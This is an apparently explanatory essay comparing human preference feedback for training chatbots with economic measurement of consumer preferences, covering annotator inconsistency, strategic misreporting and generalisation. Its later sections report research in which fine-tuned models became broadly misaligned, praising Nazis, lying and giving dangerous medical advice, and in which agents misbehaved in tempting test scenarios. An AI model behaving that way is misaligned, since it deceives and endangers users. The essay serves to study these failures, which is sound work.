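A shopper who buys a $30 kettle gives up whatever else the money would have bought and has to live with the kettle. Because the buyer bears the consequences of a careless choice, economists have some reason to think that a purchase reflects what the buyer wants. A paid annotator who picks one answer over another usually gives up nothing, because the pay is the same either way and somebody else will use the answer. The choice may still be sincere, but it may also be a guess, and a guess and a firm preference look the same in the training data.

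### Scoring the same thing twice

One way to tell them apart is to check whether the same person gives similar items similar scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

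By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. These figures overstate the inconsistency, because similar items are not always equivalent. In about half of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two chatbot answers were not identical. Four of the seven pairs of PluriHarms requests differed in substance. For example, an annotator can consistently rate asking for pupils' personal details as more harmful than asking how a school records grades.

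The other three pairs are a better test because the requests in each pair differed only in wording. The two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Consistency also depended on the subject. It was 89% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives but 58% for the reactor requests.

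### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had scored exactly the same answer more than once, with a difference of at least 15 points. They sorted these into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Example | One person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
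| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

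People with no attitude have no view but give a score because the task requires one. People form a constructed preference as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, the same person could reasonably find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task or the way someone did it. The person who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question had probably not read it. The genuine preference was about something the person seemed to care about but had not settled.

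The researchers looked only at inconsistent scores, which excludes every stable preference, so the single genuine case doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare. They also sorted the answers using their own judgment of what each was worth.

Annotators can also be consistent without answering the developer's question. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still be perfectly consistent.

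Annotators with no view do limited damage if they answer at random. Suppose 73% of the annotators who have a view prefer answer A to answer B, but 40% of all annotators have no view and choose at random. A then wins 64% of comparisons instead of 73%, and the difference between the fitted scores shrinks from about 1 to 0.57, but A still scores higher. If the annotators with no view all choose the longer answer instead, and B is longer, A wins only 44% of comparisons and B scores higher.

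### Leaving out the less consistent annotators

In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators did lean in one direction. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of the person's scores in random groups of the same size}}$$

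A ratio near 1 means a person's scores within a theme vary about as much as their scores for unrelated requests. The filter keeps only annotators whose ratio is below the median. To imitate a small annotation budget, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a cut-off of 50 points. They report that filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests and raised average harm scores by about 13 points.

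Both effects are probably smaller than they sound. The 13-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If each half gave the same number of scores, dropping one changes the overall average by only half that gap, or between six and seven points. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers kept only the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they kept only the less consistent half. So some verdicts are close enough to change whichever half is dropped.

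The ratio can also penalize careful judgment. Someone who gives 10 to a general question about drugs and 90 to a request for a recipe has a good reason for the high variance within that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model. Still, people with higher ratios gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65, so a developer can't assume that inconsistency is random noise that cancels out. A developer also couldn't easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in it.

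### Choosing between acceptable answers

Annotators may also have to choose one answer when they would be happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 people in Malaysia accept any number of answers. Each of 107 prompts had three possible answers, and three people judged each one. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

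Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural or historical viewpoints. The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more majority-approved answers is weak evidence for this, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the figure would have been about 80%. The participants' written reasons, some of which refer to local customs and circumstances, are better evidence.

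The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. A shopper who likes two jams can buy both, and one who likes neither can buy nothing. An annotator who has to pick one answer can't report liking both or neither, although a developer could easily add those options to the form.

### Shoppers construct preferences too

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

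In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) let supermarket customers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before the customers tried their choice again. The customers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Giving them more reason to care made no difference, according to *The Psychologist*.

Missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary, and an ordinary annotation platform records the choice a person actually made. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* finds that many participants in such experiments notice the swap without reporting it. In both the jam study and the chatbot study, people readily defended choices they hadn't made.

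McFadden concedes in ACCESS Magazine that perceptions control people's choices and that context affects those perceptions, especially when the options are unfamiliar. Drivers, for instance, pay more attention to parking charges than to the falling value of their car. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that an irrelevant number, such as part of someone's social security number, can strongly influence what they will pay for a familiar product. People then value better or larger versions more highly, so their demand looks orderly even though it started from an arbitrary point. Experience with a product did not reduce the effect. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same economists found that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it, which is close to having no attitude toward it.

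Economists also use answers that people give without spending money. McFadden says that asking people what they would do in carefully designed hypothetical situations has greatly improved forecasts for new products.

Purchases and ratings therefore differ mostly in degree. The difference is small when one answer is clearly better than the other, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences in such cases. Comparisons may also be more stable than the scores in PRISM and PluriHarms. For example, someone who scores two answers 60 and 80 one day and 40 and 65 the next still prefers the second answer.

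The difference is larger for unfamiliar questions about values. McFadden thinks people learn habits that protect them from their own misperceptions, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting how far apart two towns look. But an annotator who misjudges a request about a reactor may never learn of the mistake, whereas a commuter who misjudges the walk to the bus stop finds out the next morning.

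Users who rate answers to their own questions fall somewhere in between, since they use the answers themselves but pay nothing to rate them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check whether they rate carefully. The developer shows users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers. This could identify people who click at random, but it would also reduce the influence of anyone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

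### When exaggeration pays

People who know exactly what they want may still misreport it, but a shopper has almost no reason to. Suppose a million people each buy ten packets of tea a year, and one of them stops, hoping to lower the price. Total demand falls by a millionth, which has no noticeable effect on the price, and that person goes without tea.

An annotator can have much more influence than a single consumer. If InstructGPT's 40 or so labellers had contributed equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that because pooled comparisons follow the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences.

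For example, suppose five annotators compare every pair of three answers. Three of them rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, A second and C last. If everyone is honest, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 80%. B's average is 70%, so A scores highest. Now suppose the two who favour B falsely claim that C is better than A. A's average falls to 60%, B's remains 70%, and B scores highest. These annotators only have to misreport their preference to get this result, whereas a shopper could give the same false signal only by buying C.

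This tactic depends on training the system to favour the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that annotators gain nothing by misreporting if the system instead reproduces how often they choose each answer, provided that annotators always pick the answer they say they prefer and the system faces the same choices in use as they did. Claiming that C is better than A would then make the system choose C over A more often.

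It is less clear how often annotators would try this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats them as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, but many contractors may neither understand this nor care how the model behaves. A single user among hundreds of millions has about as little influence as a single shopper. But a large group of users could coordinate their ratings while giving up almost nothing, whereas people who boycott a product have to do without it.

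### Protection against misreporting

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show that estimating each person's preferences separately and adding them up is not strategyproof. Suppose Priya values only detail and Tom values only warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 units of both, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. A has the higher total utility, 1 against 0.75. But if Priya chooses as though she gave warmth a weight of −1, this cancels Tom's weight. The calculated totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the system chooses B, which gives Priya 0.25 more utility than A would and Tom 0.5 less.

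Fully preventing strategic answers can greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method delivers at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility in the worst case, or 2.5% with 40 annotators. The proof draws on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Real losses may be much smaller, as they were in Wojtowicz and colleagues' tests of the lottery rule. That rule is strategyproof because it in effect lets a randomly chosen person decide.

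Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the median of people's weights for each feature instead of the average. If three annotators give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 3, both the median and the average are 2. If the third claims a weight of 100, the average jumps to about 34 but the median is still 2. Because the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, annotators can still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as they supply more comparisons. Apart from constants, slower-growing factors and how well the comparisons cover the relevant answers, the loss in average utility is at most

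$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator. If the number of annotators doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The guarantee also assumes that the system can vary each feature independently, which it can't do if its only options are Priya and Tom's two answers.

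The median doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle, which limits the effect of exaggeration but also means that sincere strong preferences get no extra weight. In the college example, the median would still favor essay tips.

Payments offer another approach. Rawat mentions schemes such as Bayesian truth serum, which reward honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from economics, in which people pay for any loss their reports impose on others. If one unit of utility is worth $100 to both Priya and Tom, Priya's lie gains her $25 but costs Tom $50. She would have to pay the $50, so lying would no longer be worthwhile.

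Charging annotators for influence would make giving feedback more like buying something. It would also bring back a problem with measuring welfare in money, since people to whom $50 matters little could afford more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

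## Prices, demand models and trained models in unfamiliar situations

Annotators judge only a tiny fraction of what users will later ask, even if they answer honestly and a developer combines their answers well. But training on those judgments can change how the system behaves on everything else. Economists also face conditions nobody has observed, but a trained model responds to them differently from a market price or a demand model.

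### New trades, listed attributes and learned features

Suppose a frost destroys a third of the world's coffee crop. Importers compete for what is left, and the price rises until buyers want no more than sellers have. New trades set the new price, so nobody needs to predict it. But this works only for things people trade. A drink that nobody has sold yet has no price, and even the exact prices of coffee and tea aren't enough to determine one.

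An economist can forecast demand for the new drink from attributes it shares with existing options, as McFadden's team did for BART. Suppose past sales imply that each milligram of caffeine adds 0.01 to a drink's utility and each dollar of price subtracts 0.5. Coffee with 100 mg at $3 then has a utility of −0.5, and the new drink, with 60 mg at $2, has −0.4. By the logit formula, about 52% of buyers would choose the new drink over coffee. The forecast may be badly wrong if the drink is bitter, because bitterness isn't among the model's listed attributes, but a critic can notice that omission by reading the list.

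A reward model also scores answers unlike any that annotators compared. The developer chooses the training data and the type of network, but the network learns during training which features to base its scores on, and the developer usually can't list them. If the preferred answers in the data were both more accurate and more formal, the network may have learned to reward accuracy, formality or a mixture. All of these fit the annotators' comparisons, but they give different scores to an accurate but casual answer.

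| | Market price | Demand model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When conditions change | New trades form a new price | The economist enters the new conditions and recalculates | The model applies what it learned under the old conditions |
| Basis for judging something new | None until people trade it | Attributes the economist listed | Features that formed during training |
| How people notice a mistake | Shortages or unsold stock | Reading the list, or comparing the forecast with later sales | Tests that happen to cover the case, or users' complaints |

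The last two columns differ only in degree, since an economist who let a neural network find the attributes would no longer have a readable list of them. A price differs more fundamentally from both because it isn't a prediction.

### The Lucas critique

A complete list of attributes doesn't help if people follow different rules under the new conditions. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy.

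Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explains this with American football. A team that fails to move the ball ten yards in four attempts must hand it over. A team deep in its own half with one attempt left usually kicks the ball far away. A forecaster who knew nothing about the game could see that Houston had done this nearly every time all season and correctly predict that it would do so next week. But if the league allowed six attempts, Houston would have no reason to kick on the fourth.

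Lucas describes the usual forecasting model as

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is policy, $\varepsilon_t$ is chance, and $\theta$ stands for numbers estimated from past behaviour. To evaluate a new policy, the forecaster changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. Lucas objects that $\theta$ summarizes people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so it will change too. In the football example, $x$ is the number of attempts and $\theta$ is how often Houston kicks on the fourth.

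The remedy is to model people's aims separately from the rules they face. A forecaster who knew that Houston wanted to keep the ball and score could work out what it would do if it had six attempts. Rawat and Rust defend structural models, such as the one of Danish car owners, for this reason. They draw the same contrast between inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning, which only copies what a demonstrator did.

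The critique matters more in some cases than in others. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* studied the US Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979. It found little evidence that the change directly altered the relationship between inflation and unemployment before 1982, but substantial evidence that it altered the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates.

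### When the representative changes

A representative consumer can also fail after a policy change even when everybody's preferences stay the same. Kirman points out that many policies affect some people more than others, so a representative whose choices matched the total beforehand may not match it afterwards. One of his examples is a 1991 study by Kupiec and Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Some people had proposed stricter requirements to calm the stock market. In Kupiec and Sharpe's model, the new rule affects only certain investors. An economist can construct a representative investor both before and after the change, but the two differ, so using the first to predict the rule's effect gives misleading results.

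For example, suppose cautious investors own half of all the money and put 50% of it into shares. Bold investors own the other half and borrow enough to hold shares worth 150% of their money. Together they hold shares worth 100% of their money, so their representative investor borrows nothing, and a ban on borrowing appears to have no effect. But the bold investors would have to cut their holdings to 100%, and total demand for shares at the old prices would fall by a quarter. The new representative investor puts only 75% of its money into shares, so it looks more cautious than the old one, although nobody's tastes have changed.

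The "mythical user" behind a pooled reward model also depends on the circumstances in which the comparisons were made. Suppose most of the comparisons are of recipes, and 70% of annotators prefer short ones. The reward model may then give higher scores to short answers to medical questions too, even if most of the same people would want more detail there.

The main theory of pooled feedback doesn't cover this problem. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and set aside how to estimate preferences about one prompt from comparisons made for similar prompts. They also assume that the trained model can give the best permitted answers to each prompt separately. Their bounds on distortion apply only to the subject that annotators judged, not to how the same training changes answers about other subjects.

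### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Evidence about such side effects comes from experiments on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), every example answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

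They also fine-tuned models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control used the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the effect. The researchers suggested that the model responds to what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions.

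Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
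| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so fine-tuning itself probably accounts for part of their decline. But insecure code lowered scores much more in all four cases.

### Malicious characters or nearby prompts

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, GPT-4o had already learned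 from its original training text to represent malicious characters, and fine-tuning made it behave like one.

Two other papers support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant internal activity before any fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to such features in four other models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination.

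Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a different explanation. They measured how close the original model's internal representation of a prompt was to its representation of the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure comes from the layer of each model where the pattern was strongest, but many layers showed it. When the researchers only instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Rewriting the fine-tuning data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half even though the content stayed the same.

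The two explanations are partly compatible. The experiments that strengthen or suppress a feature show that something like a malicious character can cause the behaviour, while distance helps predict which prompts will bring it out. But Li and colleagues also have evidence against a single mechanism. They identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned.

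Similarity between prompts matters in practice because real training data contain mostly good examples with a few bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when they asked the same questions but told it to format its answer as a Python string. In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

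The second control dataset had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes still gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

In these failures, the training examples directly demonstrate the behaviour the researchers want, but its effects extend surprisingly far. This differs from overoptimization, in which heavy training produces answers that a reward model scores too highly.

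### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

Broad generalization can also help, because a model that learned a sensible principle from a few thousand examples could apply it to cases no annotator had seen. Chloe Li and four co-authors introduced Model Spec Midtraining in 2026 to encourage this kind of generalization. Before fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on documents that discuss how it should behave and why. The idea resembles the economists' remedy for the Lucas critique, because a model that has learned the aim behind a behaviour might still behave appropriately when circumstances change.

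In one of their experiments, the researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of documents. One set connects a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and the other connects it with America. They then fine-tune both copies on the same examples, in which the assistant favours cream cheese. If the documents influence what the model learns from those examples, the first copy should come to favour affordable things in general and the second should become more pro-American.

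Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this as closely as they could with six models. They point out that documents about America could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese examples. To separate the two effects, they calculated

$$I=T_{11}-T_{01}-T_{10}+T_{00}$$

where $T$ measures how strongly the model favours affordability or America. The first subscript is 1 if the model was trained on the documents, and the second is 1 if it was fine-tuned on the cheese examples. Suppose $T$ is 0.2 with neither, 0.4 with the documents alone, 0.2 with the cheese alone and 0.6 with both. Then $I$ is 0.2, the extra effect of combining them.

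The test measured the effect in six models for two values, affordability and America. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest effect, 0.199, was for affordability in the model Nemo, which showed almost no effect for America. The largest effect for America, 0.160, was in the model Llama, which showed none for affordability. Teaching a reason can change what a model learns from the same examples, but it did so unreliably in this test.

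The original researchers got better results in a more practical experiment, which tested how often models acting as agents misbehaved in situations designed to tempt them.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found 3% instead of 5%, and 11% instead of 7%. The benefit over fine-tuning alone is therefore very large for one model and small for the other.

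They then replaced 2% of the roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the specification. The midtrained Qwen2.5's misbehaviour rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without midtraining. With 20% bad examples, the midtrained model misbehaved as often as the original. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80%.

### Two rules that usually agree

Baines and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost. Others trained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All then received 8,192 example assignments in which both approaches favoured the same crew. In tests where the two approaches conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit models assigned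 the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite approach. After this change, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. But in conversation, the charter models still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

This is less surprising than the 2% suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both approaches, so they provide no evidence about which is correct. Suppose a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake in 10% of the conflicting cases, while one who maximizes profit picks it in 90%. Each conflicting case in which the dispatcher picks the cheapest crew then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by nine. Seven such cases would outweigh initial odds of a million to one in favour of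 the charter.

Midtraining did help with clauses that the fine-tuning examples left out. When the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described these two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

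OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found even less benefit from a different kind of document. It describes training a model on 230,000 stories, articles and other texts about AI systems that choose well in difficult situations. This improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations, but the benefit mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and tasks. On one conversational test, a model trained on texts about AI systems that behave badly did better. The study's texts give examples of conduct rather than explaining a specification, so the result doesn't refute Model Spec Midtraining. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which documents about a written constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

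### What this implies for pooled feedback

In the insecure-code experiment and Model Spec Midtraining, researchers trained models on texts and example answers, not with a reward model fitted to many annotators' choices. The results therefore can't show that combining the judgments of people who disagree makes a model generalize badly.

They do show that a developer can't assume training on one subject affects only that subject. Besides fine-tuning on example answers, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a grader that gave higher scores to incorrect answers, and this also produced emergent misalignment. That is closer to RLHF, although the grader was a language model following instructions, not a summary of human preferences. When they fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the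 original was already slightly misaligned. This is some reason to doubt that annotators' ordinary mistakes would turn a chatbot malicious.

The cheese experiment points to a more likely problem. Suppose one annotator prefers an answer recommending cream cheese because it is cheap, and another because it is American. Their choices are identical, so the pooled data contain no disagreement for a statistical method to detect. But the two annotators would disagree about an expensive American car. The trained model's recommendation about the car may depend more on its earlier training than on either annotator's preferences. A developer could ask annotators for their reasons, but would then have to combine those as well.

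Baines and colleagues come closest to testing open disagreement in a version of the shipping task where 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. The charter models became less committed to the charter, and the profit models became less committed to profit. This suggests that conflicting examples can weaken a principle learned earlier even when neither side is in the majority. But the researchers wrote each set of examples to follow a clear rule, and annotators' choices are seldom so consistent.

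### Telling helpful from harmful generalization

A model can answer familiar questions well under either outcome, so the tests have to include cases where the intended principle and its likely rivals lead to different choices, as the shipping task does. They should cover what a model does as well as the rules it endorses, since the charter models kept endorsing a rule they had mostly stopped following.

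Testers also need to vary the wording and format of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to remove emergent misalignment from answers to their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good examples and still found misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the insecure-code data, several times the rate on standard questions. Li and colleagues' distance measure could help testers find such prompts before training begins.

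To test pooled feedback, a developer could collect comparisons on a range of subjects, then train one model on comparisons from some of the subjects and a second on comparisons from all of them. The same annotators would then judge answers from both models, and from the original model, on the subjects left out of the first model's training. If the first model did nearly as well as the second, its training would have carried over something the annotators wanted. If it did worse than the original, its training would have done harm on subjects where it had received no feedback. The developer should report the results separately for groups of annotators who gave different reasons for the same choices, because an average could hide that a model had adopted one group's reasons and applied them to everyone.
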